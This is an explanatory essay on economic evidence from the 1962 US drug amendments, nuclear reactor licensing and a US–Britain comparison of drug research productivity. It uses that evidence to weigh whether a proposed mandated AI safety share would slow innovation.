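# Evidence from drug and nuclear regulation on whether safety mandates slow innovation

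## What the 1962 drug law and nuclear licensing required

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine or run a nuclear reactor until a federal agency approves it, a system called approval regulation. Congress introduced a form of it for drugs in 1938 and tightened it sharply in 1962, when it began to require proof of efficacy (that a drug does what its maker claims) as well as safety. Reactors have needed federal licences since the 1950s, and the licensing rules became much stricter in the 1970s. In both industries new products became rarer and more expensive, and economists have argued ever since about how much of that the rules caused.

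The argument now also interests people who write about artificial intelligence, because some of them propose a required safety share. This rule would make an AI developer devote at least a set fraction, perhaps a tenth or a third, of its research staff, its compute (the processing power that trains and runs its models) or its budget to safety. Whatever goes to safety is then unavailable for making the models more capable.

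Rules that tell firms how to divide their research budgets have no track record, so people look to drugs and nuclear reactors as the closest precedents. Both were research-heavy industries that came under much stricter federal rules at a known time, and researchers have compared the number of products and their costs before and after. The comparison is loose because the FDA and the nuclear regulators decided whether a finished product could be used, not how a firm divided its research budget. How loose it is depends on what the rules required.

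### The drug law of 1938

Until 1938 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked under a 1906 law that dealt mainly with false labels and adulterated goods. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, the law professor David Cavers described the agency as by and large "a policing organization, acting after the event". Cavers, who had helped draft the first reform bill in 1933, thought a comprehensive licensing system would have been politically unattainable.

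In 1937 a Tennessee company, Massengill, sold a liquid sulfa drug (an early antibacterial) dissolved in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. After the deaths, Congress passed a bill in 1938 that required drugs to be approved before sale. None of the earlier bills had included that requirement, according to the economist Marc Law's history of American food and drug regulation.

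Section 505 of the U.S. *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) barred anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without first filing an application. The application had to include full reports of the firm's safety tests, the drug's composition, a description of the manufacturing process, the proposed label, and samples if the agency requested them. A drug counted as new if qualified experts did not generally recognise it as safe for the use on its label.

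Before the 1962 law, a drug application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing. Before that day, the Secretary (the cabinet officer above the FDA) could postpone the date by written notice, to no later than 180 days after filing, to allow time to study the application. If the agency had not issued a refusal by whichever date applied, the firm could sell the drug. Some accounts give the waiting period as 60 days and others as 180, and both numbers are in the text of the law. The 1962 law also has a 180-day limit, with a quite different effect, which may explain some of the confusion.

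Before 1962, a drug application was approved automatically if the FDA did not act in time, but the 1938 Act required the Secretary to refuse it if the tests were inadequate, if the results failed to show that the drug was safe, or if he had too little information to decide. The National Academies' *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety* therefore seems to overstate the change for safety when it describes the 1962 reform as shifting the burden of proof to manufacturers from the FDA, which previously had to prove harm.

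The 1938 Act also left a gap by exempting drugs meant solely for investigation by qualified experts. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, firms could distribute these drugs freely to qualified investigators as long as the label identified them as investigational.

### Kefauver, thalidomide and the law of 1962

The 1962 law began as an effort to lower drug prices. Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee senator who chaired the Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly, opened hearings on the industry in 1959. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), he believed that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising was misleading them. Hemphill and Sampat (2025) report in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals* that he wanted to deny patents on modified molecules that worked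 no better than the original, and to make firms license every patented drug to competitors after three years for a royalty of at most 8 percent of sales.

By the summer of 1962, the bill had lost its patent provisions, Kefauver had disowned what remained, and it looked set to fail.

Thalidomide revived Kefauver's bill. Doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere had given the sedative to pregnant women for morning sickness, and thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs. An American company had applied to sell it as Kevadon, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, refused to approve it because the safety evidence was thin and more anecdotal than clinical. The company had already sent the drug to 1,200 American physicians without the FDA's knowledge, presumably under the exemption for investigational drugs, and the FDA ties 17 births of deformed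 infants in the United States to it. Kefauver brought back his bill with new provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent a repetition. Both houses passed it unanimously on October 2, 1962, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) centred on proof of efficacy. The FDA now had to refuse a drug if there was no "substantial evidence" that it would have the effect its label claimed, and Congress defined such evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA also had to apply this requirement to drugs it had allowed onto the market based on safety alone between 1938 and 1962, and firms had to stop selling those that failed.

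Proving efficacy was a heavy demand because small benefits take large trials to detect. Suppose that half of all patients with an illness recover untreated, and that a drug raises this to 70 percent. With the usual conventions of a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs a little under 100 patients in each of the treated and control groups. If the drug raises recovery only to 60 percent, each group needs about 390. Halving the benefit roughly quadruples the size of the trial. Proving efficacy is therefore most expensive for drugs that help a little, and in 1962 nobody could say how many useful drugs were of that kind.

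Congress also gave the FDA control over clinical trials, ending the loose distribution that had put thalidomide into 1,200 doctors' surgeries. The agency could require a company to submit results from animal tests and other preclinical work before giving a new drug to any patient. It could also require investigators to agree in writing to supervise the patients themselves and pass the drug to nobody else, and it could require records and reports from the trial. Investigators had to tell patients that the drug was experimental and obtain their consent, unless they judged this not feasible or against the patient's interests.

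The 1962 law also gave the FDA authority over prescription drug advertisements and required them to carry accurate information about side effects. In 1938 Congress had left drug advertisements to the Federal Trade Commission, while the FDA regulated labels.

The 1962 law also ended automatic approval. A firm could sell a new drug only once the FDA had approved it, and the agency had 180 days to approve the application or offer the firm a hearing on it. According to the National Academies, that limit was largely impossible to meet in practice. A missed deadline, which had let a drug onto the market under the old law, now kept it off, and the firm bore the cost of the delay.

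### Only partly a safety mandate

Firms already had to show that a drug was safe before 1962, and Kelsey blocked thalidomide under the 1938 law. Congress mainly added a requirement that firms show the drug works. Critics of the FDA often point this out. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the cancer researcher Vincent DeVita on the paradox that a scare about safety led to a rule about effectiveness.

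The critics are right to distinguish efficacy from safety, but the distinction can be overstated. The preclinical reports, the supervision of trials, the new manufacturing standards, the duty to report side effects and the end of automatic approval all bear on safety. Efficacy also affects safety, because a drug that does nothing can harm a patient who takes it instead of one that works. Because one statute introduced all these changes together, a study that compares the years before and after 1962 measures their combined effect and cannot isolate the effect of the safety provisions, however carefully it counts new drugs. If the law did reduce the number of new drugs, the most likely reason is the cost of proving benefit, so the reduction is weak evidence about the cost of a rule that concerns only harm.

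### How the United States licensed reactors

Nuclear licensing is a safety mandate without this complication. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, licensed civilian reactors until Congress broke it up in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975.

A utility needed a construction permit to build a nuclear plant and an operating licence to run it. It applied for the permit with a preliminary design, and could start building after a safety review and a public hearing. It applied for the licence years later, when the plant was nearly finished and the design was final. Taylor, Ford and Reinschmidt (2010), in *The impact of regulatory licensing processes on U.S. civilian nuclear power plant project performance*, attribute the system's problems to the rule that a plant had to meet all current requirements to get its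 operating licence, including any the regulator had adopted since construction began.

A backfit is a new safety requirement applied to a reactor already licensed or under construction. Engineers and utilities also called this "ratcheting", since the requirements went up and seldom came down. A rule that costs little to meet at the design stage can cost a great deal once construction is well under way, because the builder has to redesign, tear out and rebuild while the rest of the plant sits idle and interest accrues on the money borrowed to build it. For a utility that has already spent $1 billion and borrows at 10 percent, a 15-month delay adds about $127 million in interest, on top of the cost of the new equipment. This is why studies of reactors often use the overnight cost, which is what the plant would cost if the utility could build it at once and pay no interest during construction.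 The measure makes plants with different building times comparable, but it leaves out the interest caused by delays, which is one of the main costs of a backfit.

In *Effects of environmental protection and public safety regulatory practices*, an early MIT study based on a survey of electric utilities, Golay and Saragossi (1978) concluded that longer construction, with the added interest, was the major cause of the rapid rise in the capital cost of nuclear plants. NRC-imposed redesign and rework accounted for half of construction delays on average, which they put at 15 months. They did not blame inefficient regulation, however. They called the frequent and costly backfits the inevitable result of the way the industry had chosen to commercialise the technology.

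The NRC has since introduced a one-step licence, meant to settle safety questions before construction. Taylor and colleagues tested it in a simulation model and found that public alarm about nuclear risks could still raise requirements and therefore costs.

### What "slowing" can mean

People who say that regulation slowed an industry may mean that the industry released fewer products, released them later, spent more to develop them, or developed different ones. A rule can have any one of these effects without the others.

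Every study of whether a rule slowed innovation has to estimate what would have happened without it, using evidence such as the years before the rule, another country, or firms that the rule affected less. Most of the disagreement among economists comes from this estimate.

The usual measure of drug innovation is the number of new chemical entities (NCEs), drugs that contain a single compound not marketed before. That number fell after 1962, but the years just before the law may be an unusually high baseline. Hemphill and Sampat describe the 1950s as a golden era that drew on the research effort of the Second World War. If firms had already made the easier discoveries (the hypothesis of a depletion of research opportunities), the number would have fallen whatever the law required.

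Manufacturers also attributed the decline in new drugs to lost patent time. A firm patented its compound on discovery and then spent years of the patent's 17-year term on trials. If the patent issued in 1970 and the trials ended in 1975, the firm had only 12 years left to earn its money back. By this account, the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs partly by shortening the time firms could sell them under patent, and Congress could fix that without changing the trial requirements. In 1984 Congress restored some of the lost time.

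A rule that only delays new products can look like one that reduces their number. Suppose an industry launches 40 drugs a year, and a new rule delays each one by two years but stops none. Almost no drugs appear for two years, and then launches return to 40 a year. If the rule instead ends a quarter of all projects, launches fall to 30 a year and stay there. Over a short enough period, the delay looks worse. Measuring the delay requires the date the drug would otherwise have gone on sale, and researchers usually substitute the date it went on sale abroad. The gap between that date and its sale in the United States is the drug lag. For a reactor, the comparison is with the building schedule it would otherwise have followed, but a utility can also lengthen a schedule for its own reasons, such as weak demand for electricity.

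Research productivity is the number of new products per dollar of research spending, so it falls when each product costs more to develop. An industry that spends $4 billion a year at $100 million a drug gets 40 drugs. If the cost per drug doubles, it gets 20 unless it also doubles its spending. In that case the count stays at 40, and anyone who looks only at the count will see no effect. Recent estimates that Hemphill and Sampat cite put the cost of an approved drug above $1.5 billion, including the cost of the many candidates that fail. Regulation does not account for all of that cost. Controlled trials had been spreading through medicine since the 1940s, and drug companies would have run some of them without the 1962 law. It is hard to estimate how much testing firms would have paid for anyway, because the law and the science changed together.

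A rule can also change which products appear. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review of failures in drug development, reports an argument that demanding regulators make companies choose their candidates more carefully, so the drugs they submit are more likely to win approval. A fall in the number of new drugs would then be partly a fall in the number of bad ones. The count of NCEs also misses generic drugs, an industry the law helped create by accident. When the FDA applied the efficacy test to older drugs, it had to decide how to treat firms that wanted to copy those that passed, and the shortcut it created for them in 1969 was the start of the generic drug industry. In electricity, the substitute was usually another kind of power station. Golay and Saragossi treat coal as the main rival to nuclear power for round-the-clock supply, so a utility that gave up on a reactor in the 1970s might well have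 built a coal plant instead, which a count of reactors would miss.

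## Counts of new drugs before and after 1962

Drug companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Both figures come from economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), and most later arguments about the 1962 law start from them.

Peltzman took his counts from Paul de Haen, Inc., a New York company that kept lists of new drug products. The lists also cover less novel products, mostly new combinations of existing drugs and copies under new brand names. The number of these fell even further, from 297.9 a year to 94.4. Peltzman concentrated on new chemical entities because they include almost all the important advances in treatment and cost about three times as much to develop as a combination.

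New chemical entities averaged 43.5 a year from 1959 to 1962, then fell to 17.0 from 1963 to 1966 and 15.3 from 1967 to 1970. A fixed delay of two or three years would have stopped lowering the annual count by about 1966, so delay alone cannot explain the low numbers in the late 1960s unless the delays kept getting longer.

### Peltzman's forecast

Peltzman built a model of the demand for new drugs to estimate how many drugs firms would have introduced without the law. He fitted the model to the years before the law and used it to forecast the years after.

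In Peltzman's model, the number of drug formulas that firms want to have available to sell depends on how big they expect the market to be. They judge this from current numbers of prescriptions and current patient spending on doctors. He relied on an estimate that before 1962 a new compound took about two years to get from clinical testing to approval, so the number of drugs introduced in any year depends on the size of the market about two years earlier.

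Firms then compare the number of formulas they want with the number that already exist. They close only part of the gap each year, because developing many drugs in a hurry costs more. Suppose firms want 500 formulas and 440 exist. If they close two-thirds of the gap each year, they introduce 40 new drugs this year. If the market then stops growing, they introduce about 13 next year and 4 the year after. In this model, firms keep introducing new drugs at a steady rate only while the market keeps growing.

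Peltzman estimated the strength of each effect from 15 annual observations, 1948 to 1962, and obtained this equation:

NCEs introduced in a year = −2,990 + 471.4 × X + 45.6 × P − 0.672 × N

X is the logarithm of the number of prescriptions filled outside hospitals, in millions. P is the logarithm of inflation-adjusted spending on doctors' services, in millions of dollars. Both are three-year averages centred on two years earlier. N is the number of NCEs that firms introduced between 1945 and the end of the previous year.

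The coefficient on N means that firms closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. The equation accounts for 80 percent of the variation in NCEs over the 15 years, with a typical error of about 5 drugs a year. A given percentage rise in prescriptions adds more than ten times as many new drugs as the same percentage rise in spending on doctors. The coefficient on spending on doctors is 1.4 times its standard error, so its true value could easily be zero.

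To forecast the years after 1962, Peltzman used the actual figures for prescriptions and doctors' services and let the stock of drugs grow as the equation predicted. The forecast rises gradually to more than 40 NCEs a year for most of the 1960s. It averages 41, close to the 40 a year that firms introduced before the law. Firms introduced about 25 fewer a year than forecast, a gap more than ten times its standard error. The gap was 15 in 1963, which Peltzman treated as a year of transition. He attributed the whole difference between the periods before and after 1962 to the law.

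On these coefficients, firms introduce 41 drugs a year in the long run if prescriptions and spending on doctors both grow by a little over 5 percent a year. If growth in both slows to about 2 percent, firms introduce about 16, as they did after 1962. Peltzman could rule out such a slowdown as the cause of the fall because he used the actual size of the market, which kept growing fast enough to support about 41.

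He also checked the result with different data, covering 42 therapeutic categories of drugs. Categories with more prescriptions, and faster growth in prescriptions, had more new drugs in 1960 to 1962, though these two factors explained only 14 percent of the differences between categories. Applied to the whole market over time, this relationship correctly implied that introductions from 1948 to 1959 averaged 109 percent of their 1960–62 level. It implied 106 percent for 1963 to 1970, but the actual figure was 43 percent.

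This check makes it less likely that the forecast is an accident of 15 annual observations. But like the main equation, it uses only the size and growth of the market, so it cannot detect a change in how hard drugs were to discover. Peltzman is more careful here than in his main conclusion, attributing the fall to "extramarket forces, such as the amendments", which allows for other causes. He also points to a brief comparison with Britain, where introductions held up better.

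Economists still use the estimate. In *Peltzman Revisited* (2021), Casey Mulligan repeats Peltzman's finding that the 1962 law cut NCEs from 41 a year to 16. He does not re-estimate the effect, and his summary of Peltzman's method does not discuss other causes of the fall.

In one of the two recent episodes Mulligan studies, the FDA made it easier to sell generic copies of drugs after 2017. Its approvals of generics rose from 54 a month in the two years before May 2017 to 73 a month in the two years after. Retail drug prices rose 3.7 percent relative to other prices in the earlier period and fell 1.5 percent in the later one. Mulligan concludes that easier entry for generics discourages some innovation, but that consumers gain more from the competition. The evidence on prices is mixed, because they fell faster, by 5.1 percent, in the next two years, when approvals slowed to 61 a month.

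The other episode is the approval of COVID-19 vaccines. A summary of the paper by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute puts Mulligan's estimate of the cost of a half-year delay at about a trillion dollars in the United States alone. Neither episode bears much on the number of new drugs after 1962, because generics copy drugs whose benefits firms have already proved, and a vaccine in a pandemic is worth far more per month than an ordinary drug. Mulligan relies on Peltzman's 1973 forecast for the effect of the 1962 law on the number of drugs.

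### When the decline began

In Peltzman's data, the annual number of NCEs peaked at 63 in 1959 and had fallen to 27 by the time the law passed, a drop of 36 in three years without any new statute. The average afterward was 16. If the number would have stayed at 27 without the law, the law reduced it by 11 a year, less than half of Peltzman's estimate of 25.

Peltzman replies that 27 was the bottom of a cycle. Introductions had gone through two large swings since the war, one starting in 1948 and one in 1955, and his equation follows both. It attributes nearly all of the fall from 63 to 27 to changes in the market and in the stock of existing drugs, and it predicts a recovery after 1962. The case for a loss of 25 drugs a year depends on that predicted recovery, which did not happen.

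The equation's fit to the slump of 1959 to 1962 is only limited support for it, because those four years are among the 15 that Peltzman used to estimate it. A stronger test would be to fit the equation to 1948–58 and check whether it predicts the slump. Fifteen observations are also few for estimating four numbers, particularly when prescriptions, doctors' services and the stock of drugs tend to rise together. The equation may reflect the real reason for the slump, or it may combine rising series in a way that happens to fit two swings.

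The FDA's own records differ from de Haen's counts. Its *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present* gives yearly counts of the applications firms filed to sell new drugs, the applications the agency approved, and the approved drugs that were new molecular entities, the agency's current name for NCEs. The table below compares four-year averages from the FDA's records with de Haen's counts.

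| Years | NCEs a year, de Haen's list | NCEs a year, FDA records | All new drug applications approved a year, FDA records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39.0 | 17.0 | 283 |
| 1955–58 | 42.0 | 18.5 | 326 |
| 1959–62 | 43.5 | 21.5 | 178 |
| 1963–66 | 17.0 | 14.0 | 61 |
| 1967–70 | 15.3 | 12.5 | 84 |

In the FDA's records, NCEs fell 30 percent, from an average of 19.0 a year before the law to 13.3 after it, compared with a 61 percent drop in Peltzman's data. Peltzman's estimated loss of 25 drugs a year is larger than the FDA's entire pre-law average.

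The two lists nearly agree for the years after 1962 but differ by more than two to one for the years before, so the size of the law's apparent effect depends on which list is right about the 1950s. One possible reason for the gap is that de Haen counted products on sale, while the FDA counted drugs with approved applications. Under the 1938 Act, a drug that experts already recognised as safe did not need an application, so some compounds may have reached pharmacies and de Haen's list without appearing in the FDA's. Neither source confirms this. Definitions evidently matter a great deal, because the FDA's table uses de Haen's figures up to 1950 and the agency's own from 1951, and the number of NCEs drops from 32 to 10 in the year of the switch. RAPS, a professional society for specialists in drug regulation, describes another count with fewer than four new compounds a year before 1950, whereas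 de Haen's figures for the 1940s average about 20.

The FDA's records also show that NCEs stayed near 13 a year until 1973 and then averaged 22 a year from 1974 to 1977, slightly more than before the law. By then firms were spending several times as much on research as in the 1950s, so research productivity had not recovered. Peltzman had to stop counting in 1970, so he saw the low point but not the later rise in the number of drugs.

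Total applications fell well before the law. Firms filed 606 in 1955 and 282 in 1962, and FDA approvals fell from 346 in 1956 to 109 in 1962. The agency's years then ran from July to June, so its 1962 ended on 30 June, more than three months before President Kennedy signed the law and just before a July article in the *Washington Post* made the thalidomide story famous in the United States. Neither the law nor the American scandal can explain a decline that was more than five years old by then. Most of these applications were not for new compounds, and the number of NCEs in the FDA's records held up until 1961, so the early decline was mainly in combinations and copies.

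One explanation is that the FDA became stricter before Congress told it to. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the agency's practice changed the drug industry more than the statutes did. A former FDA employee who reviewed the book in the magazine Asterisk agrees, and adds that parts of the industry were starting to adopt randomised controlled trials, which assign patients by chance to the drug or a comparison treatment, before 1962. According to Reason's review, *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, the agency extended its control over drug labels by rule-making in the 1950s and required firms to get its approval for package inserts and marketing brochures before sending them to doctors. Kelsey's review of thalidomide also supports this explanation. According to an account quoted by the Cato Institute, she noted gaps in the evidence for the drug's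 efficacy as well as its safety, although the law mentioned only safety.

If the agency was already tightening its practice, regulation caused part of the fall from 1959 to 1962, and Peltzman's equation wrongly treats that part as a market effect. A comparison of the years before and after October 1962 would then understate how much regulation as a whole reduced the number of new drugs. It would also overstate the effect of the 1962 statute, since some of the later tightening would have happened without it. The historians' evidence shows that officials were asking for more in the 1950s, but not how much more they asked for in 1962 than in 1958, so the size of either error remains uncertain. Rules about labels and brochures are also unlikely to make a firm abandon a new compound.

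### What else changed in the early 1960s

Peltzman's model includes demand and the stock of existing drugs but almost nothing that affects how hard or expensive it is to make a new drug. He considered the pay of research staff but lacked the data to include it. He noted that chemists' salaries rose 50.2 percent from 1961 to 1970, while production workers' hourly earnings rose 52.6 percent, so research had not become more expensive relative to manufacturing. Any other change after 1962 that affected the number of new drugs contributes to the gap between the model's forecast and the actual number, and Peltzman attributes the whole gap to the law.

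Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, economists at Duke University, thought that regulation had caused much of the decline in new drugs. Their main objection to Peltzman's method was that it could not show how much. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) makes this argument and lists the other explanations that people had offered for the decline.

The FDA at first denied that the decline was real. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in a 1974 speech that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years and that only minor ones had become rarer. Grabowski and colleagues doubted this because medical experts do not agree on which drugs are important, and most lists by academics show a decline. New drugs' share of sales also fell. The NCEs of 1957 to 1961 accounted for 20.0 percent of prescription drug sales, compared with 8.6 percent for those of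 1962 to 1966 and 5.5 percent for those of 1967 to 1971. If firms had stopped introducing only the drugs that few doctors wanted, the share would have fallen much less.

Schmidt also argued that the decline was real but natural, because research opportunities had been depleted. Doctors already had antibiotics, tranquillisers, diuretics and many other drugs, and the diseases that remained were the ones scientists understood least. He pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in England, France and Germany. Critics answered that the National Institutes of Health and others were spending vast sums on basic research, which should create new opportunities as firms used up the old ones.

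Peltzman's equation partly accounts for depletion because it includes a term for the stock of existing drugs, and the more drugs there are, the fewer new ones firms introduce. He interpreted this as firms having less need for new products, but the same coefficient would result if each discovery left fewer to make. The equation cannot capture depletion that worsened after 1962 or that began only once firms had exhausted the methods of the 1950s.

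The economist Stanley Lebergott emphasized the effect of thalidomide itself. He told a Senate subcommittee in 1973 that after the disaster doctors would be slower to prescribe new drugs, patients would be slower to want them, and firms would be slower to risk their reputations on them. He said the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing for the next couple of years". His argument also raises a problem for Peltzman's measure of demand, the total number of prescriptions, which does not change when a doctor goes back to prescribing an old drug in place of a new one.

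Dr Pettinga of the drug company Eli Lilly argued that toxicology tests, including those for harm to unborn children, had also become much more sophisticated and more expensive. He thought drug companies would have run many of these tests even if the law hadn't required them, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

Changes within drug companies are consistent with all of these explanations. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of developing an NCE rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972. In the 1950s, about one in three of the compounds that firms tested in patients reached the market. Of the compounds that 15 large firms proposed to test between 1963 and 1967, only 7.1 percent had won approval by April 1974, though a few may still have been in trials. A fall in the success rate from one in three to one in ten would cut the number of new drugs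 by 70 percent, even if firms tested as many compounds as before. But a compound can fail because the firm lacks the proof the FDA demands, because better tests reveal that the compound is toxic, because the firm has grown cautious, or because the firm has run out of good ideas and is testing worse ones.

Depletion and better toxicology should reduce the number of new drugs gradually. Caution after thalidomide should reduce it suddenly, at almost the same time as the law, because the disaster led to both. A study that counts drugs before and after 1962 might separate the law's effect from the effects of the gradual causes, if it can measure those causes, but it can't separate it from the effect of this caution.

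### Baily's attempt to measure depletion

In *Research and Development Costs and Returns* (1972), published the year before Peltzman's study, Martin Baily tried to separate the law's effect from that of depletion. He measured research productivity rather than the number of drugs. For each year from 1954 to 1969, he divided the number of NCEs that American firms had discovered and introduced by the industry's average inflation-adjusted research spending four to six years earlier.

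He then explained the changes in productivity by two things. One was the law, which he represented by a variable equal to 0 up to 1961 and 1 from 1962. The other was depletion, which he measured by the average number of new drugs a year that firms had introduced between 7 and 13 years earlier, on the reasoning that a period rich in discoveries leaves fewer to be made. His equation, as Grabowski and colleagues reproduce it, is:

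log of research productivity = 4.708 − 1.337 × (law in force) − 0.0385 × (past new drugs a year)

Because productivity is in logarithms, the coefficient of −1.337 means that the law divided it by about 3.8 (the exponential of 1.337). With depletion held constant, a new drug therefore cost about 3.8 times as much research money after 1961 as before. The coefficient of −0.0385 means that if firms had introduced ten more drugs a year in the earlier period, productivity would be about a third lower. Both effects are statistically significant, and the equation accounts for 95 percent of the variation. These results support both the FDA's critics, who blamed the law, and its defenders, who blamed depletion.

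In Baily's own table, cost rises by a factor of 2.35. Grabowski and colleagues attribute the difference to his measure of depletion, which is mixed with the effect of the law in that table. Fewer new drugs came from outside the American industry after 1962, which makes depletion less severe in Baily's formula.

The equation also depends on some strong assumptions. It treats the law as in force for all of 1962, although Congress passed it in October, so the low number of new drugs that year counts against the law. It assumes the law had the same effect in 1963 as in 1969, although by 1969 firms and officials could have adapted or the rules could have expanded. It also assumes that research spending takes five years to produce a new drug. If the law made testing slower, the drugs of 1969 came from the smaller budgets of the early 1960s, and dividing them by the larger budgets of 1963 to 1965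 makes research look less productive than it was. The law would still have delayed new drugs, but that is a different effect from raising research spending per drug.

Grabowski and colleagues re-estimated Baily's equation with five more years of data, to 1974. The coefficient on depletion shrank from −0.0385 to −0.003, which is about a quarter of its standard error. The coefficient on the law went from −1.337 to −2.26, which implies that the law multiplied the cost of a drug by 9.6 instead of 3.8. The depletion measure was not significant in any of the other versions of the equation they tried, including some that relaxed the fixed lag and the single step in 1962.

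Five more years of data should not multiply the estimated harm of a law by two and a half. This probably happened mostly because of how Baily measured depletion. For 1969, his measure covers the drugs firms introduced from 1956 to 1962, a little over 40 a year on Peltzman's figures. For 1974, it covers 1961 to 1967 and drops to a little over 20. Measured this way, depletion was much lower in 1974 than in 1969 because firms had introduced few drugs in the mid-1960s. With Baily's original coefficient, research productivity should have roughly doubled in those five years, but spending kept rising and productivity did not recover. The equation can fit the new data only if depletion has no effect and the law accounts for the whole decline.

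The 1978 result does not disprove depletion, because it may reflect a flaw in Baily's measure. That measure falls when few drugs appear, but finding few drugs in the 1960s did not restore the opportunities used up in the 1950s, so the measure is a poor guide to how many drugs remain to be found. A better one might count every discovery to date and allow for new basic science, but nobody knows how to measure the opportunities that basic science creates.

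The coefficient on the law is no more reliable. Its variable equals 1 in every year after 1961, so it captures whatever made those years different from the 1950s: the statute, the FDA's stricter practice, the scare over thalidomide, more expensive toxicology and any depletion that the other variable misses. The estimate may have grown because the FDA kept adding requirements through the early 1970s, which would be a real effect of regulation, or because the other causes kept building up. A factor of 3.8 or 9.6 is best read as the rise in the cost of a new drug after 1961 from all causes that Baily's measure of depletion did not capture.

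Grabowski and colleagues concluded that neither Peltzman nor Baily had isolated the effect of the law, and that more years of American data would not solve the problem. They chose Britain for comparison because it had the same science and a public that also remembered thalidomide, but not the 1962 law.

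## The United States compared with Britain

Until 1963, a British company only had to register a new drug with the Ministry of Health before selling it. A committee of the National Health Service classified the drug afterwards, and the service could discourage doctors from prescribing one it considered of "unproven value". In 1963, after thalidomide had injured children in Britain, the government set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs to review new drugs before they went on sale. Formal proof of efficacy became compulsory only in 1971. For most of the 1960s, Britain therefore had roughly the kind of rule that the United States had adopted in 1938, with a safety review before sale but no efficacy test.

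Britain can therefore be used to estimate what would have happened in the United States without the law. Grabowski and colleagues argued that the other explanations for the American decline should apply in Britain too. Scientific findings spread quickly between rich countries, so a depletion of research opportunities would affect both. British firms could use the same new toxicology tests, and thalidomide should have made them more cautious than American firms, since it had done more damage in Britain. Both industries spent heavily on research and had discovered drugs that doctors used worldwide. If British research also became less productive in the 1960s, the American law probably did not cause the part of the decline that the two countries shared, but it would be the leading explanation for any further fall in the United States.

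The two systems differed less than the dates suggest. The clinical pharmacologists Wardell and Lasagna write in *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) that the British committee considered efficacy as part of safety, so it would judge a drug unsafe if the drug probably did not work and carried even a slight risk.

### Research productivity in the two countries

New drugs also became rarer in Britain, which Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, took as evidence that research opportunities were being depleted. Grabowski and colleagues pointed out that many of the drugs sold in Britain were American discoveries, and that these accounted for much of the British decline. American firms had usually launched drugs at home before exporting them, and they faced legal barriers to exporting drugs that the FDA was still reviewing. An American rule could therefore delay a drug in both countries.

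To keep this effect out of the British figures, they credited each country only with the NCEs discovered in laboratories located there, so a discovery by the American firm Pfizer in Britain counted as British. Like Baily, they then divided the count by the industry's inflation-adjusted research spending about five years earlier. The table shows the resulting research productivity, in drugs per million dollars of research at 1963 prices and as an index (1966–70 = 100).

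| Period | United States, drugs per $1 million | United States, index | Britain, drugs per $1 million | Britain, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 594 | 0.408 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 138 | 0.232 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 100 | 0.144 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 74 | 0.061 | 42 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States (594 to 100) and about threefold in Britain (283 to 100), so the cost of a new drug rose about 2.1 times as much in the United States. Research spending per new American drug rose from $4.3 million to about $26 million. If it had risen only as fast as in Britain, it would have reached about $12 million. These amounts assume that firms spent all their research money on new compounds, but one estimate puts the share at about half, so the change over time is more reliable than the dollar figures.

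The gap between the two countries opened entirely in the early 1960s. From 1960–61 to 1962–66, productivity fell by a factor of 4.3 in the United States and 1.8 in Britain. It then fell faster in Britain, which closed most of the gap. By 1970–74, productivity had fallen eightfold since 1960–61 in the United States and almost sevenfold in Britain.

Grabowski and colleagues suggest that Britain caught up with the American decline in research productivity because its own efficacy rule took effect in 1971. That would support their case, since the United States already had this kind of rule. But they also changed their source for British discoveries in 1970, from a government list to de Haen's, and American firms were by then doing more of their research in Britain. They estimated the British trend only up to 1970 to exclude the effects of the 1971 rule.

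### Estimating the law's share

The division above depends on only two early years in each country. For a fuller estimate, Grabowski and colleagues fitted an equation to American data for every year from 1954 to 1974. In their equation, research productivity depends on whether the law is in force, as in Baily's, and on two steady trends, one up to 1960 and one after, which represent all other causes.

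They could have estimated the later trend from the American data, but those data already include the law's effect. They set it equal to Britain's decline from 1960 to 1970, about 15 percent a year. The result was:

log of research productivity = −0.49 − 0.85 × (law in force) − 0.10 × (years up to 1960) − 0.15 × (years after 1960)

The coefficient of −0.85 means that the law multiplied the research cost of a drug by about 2.3 (the exponential of 0.85), on top of the steady rise also seen in Britain. Its standard error is about 0.22, so the true factor could plausibly be from 1.5 to 3.7.

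Using the British trend makes the estimate of the law's effect more cautious, because a steeper trend accounts for more of the low productivity of the late 1960s and leaves less for the law to explain. When the economists estimated the trend after 1960 from the American data instead, they found a decline of about 9 percent a year. The estimated effect of the law also became much larger when they allowed for the uncertainty in the British rate.

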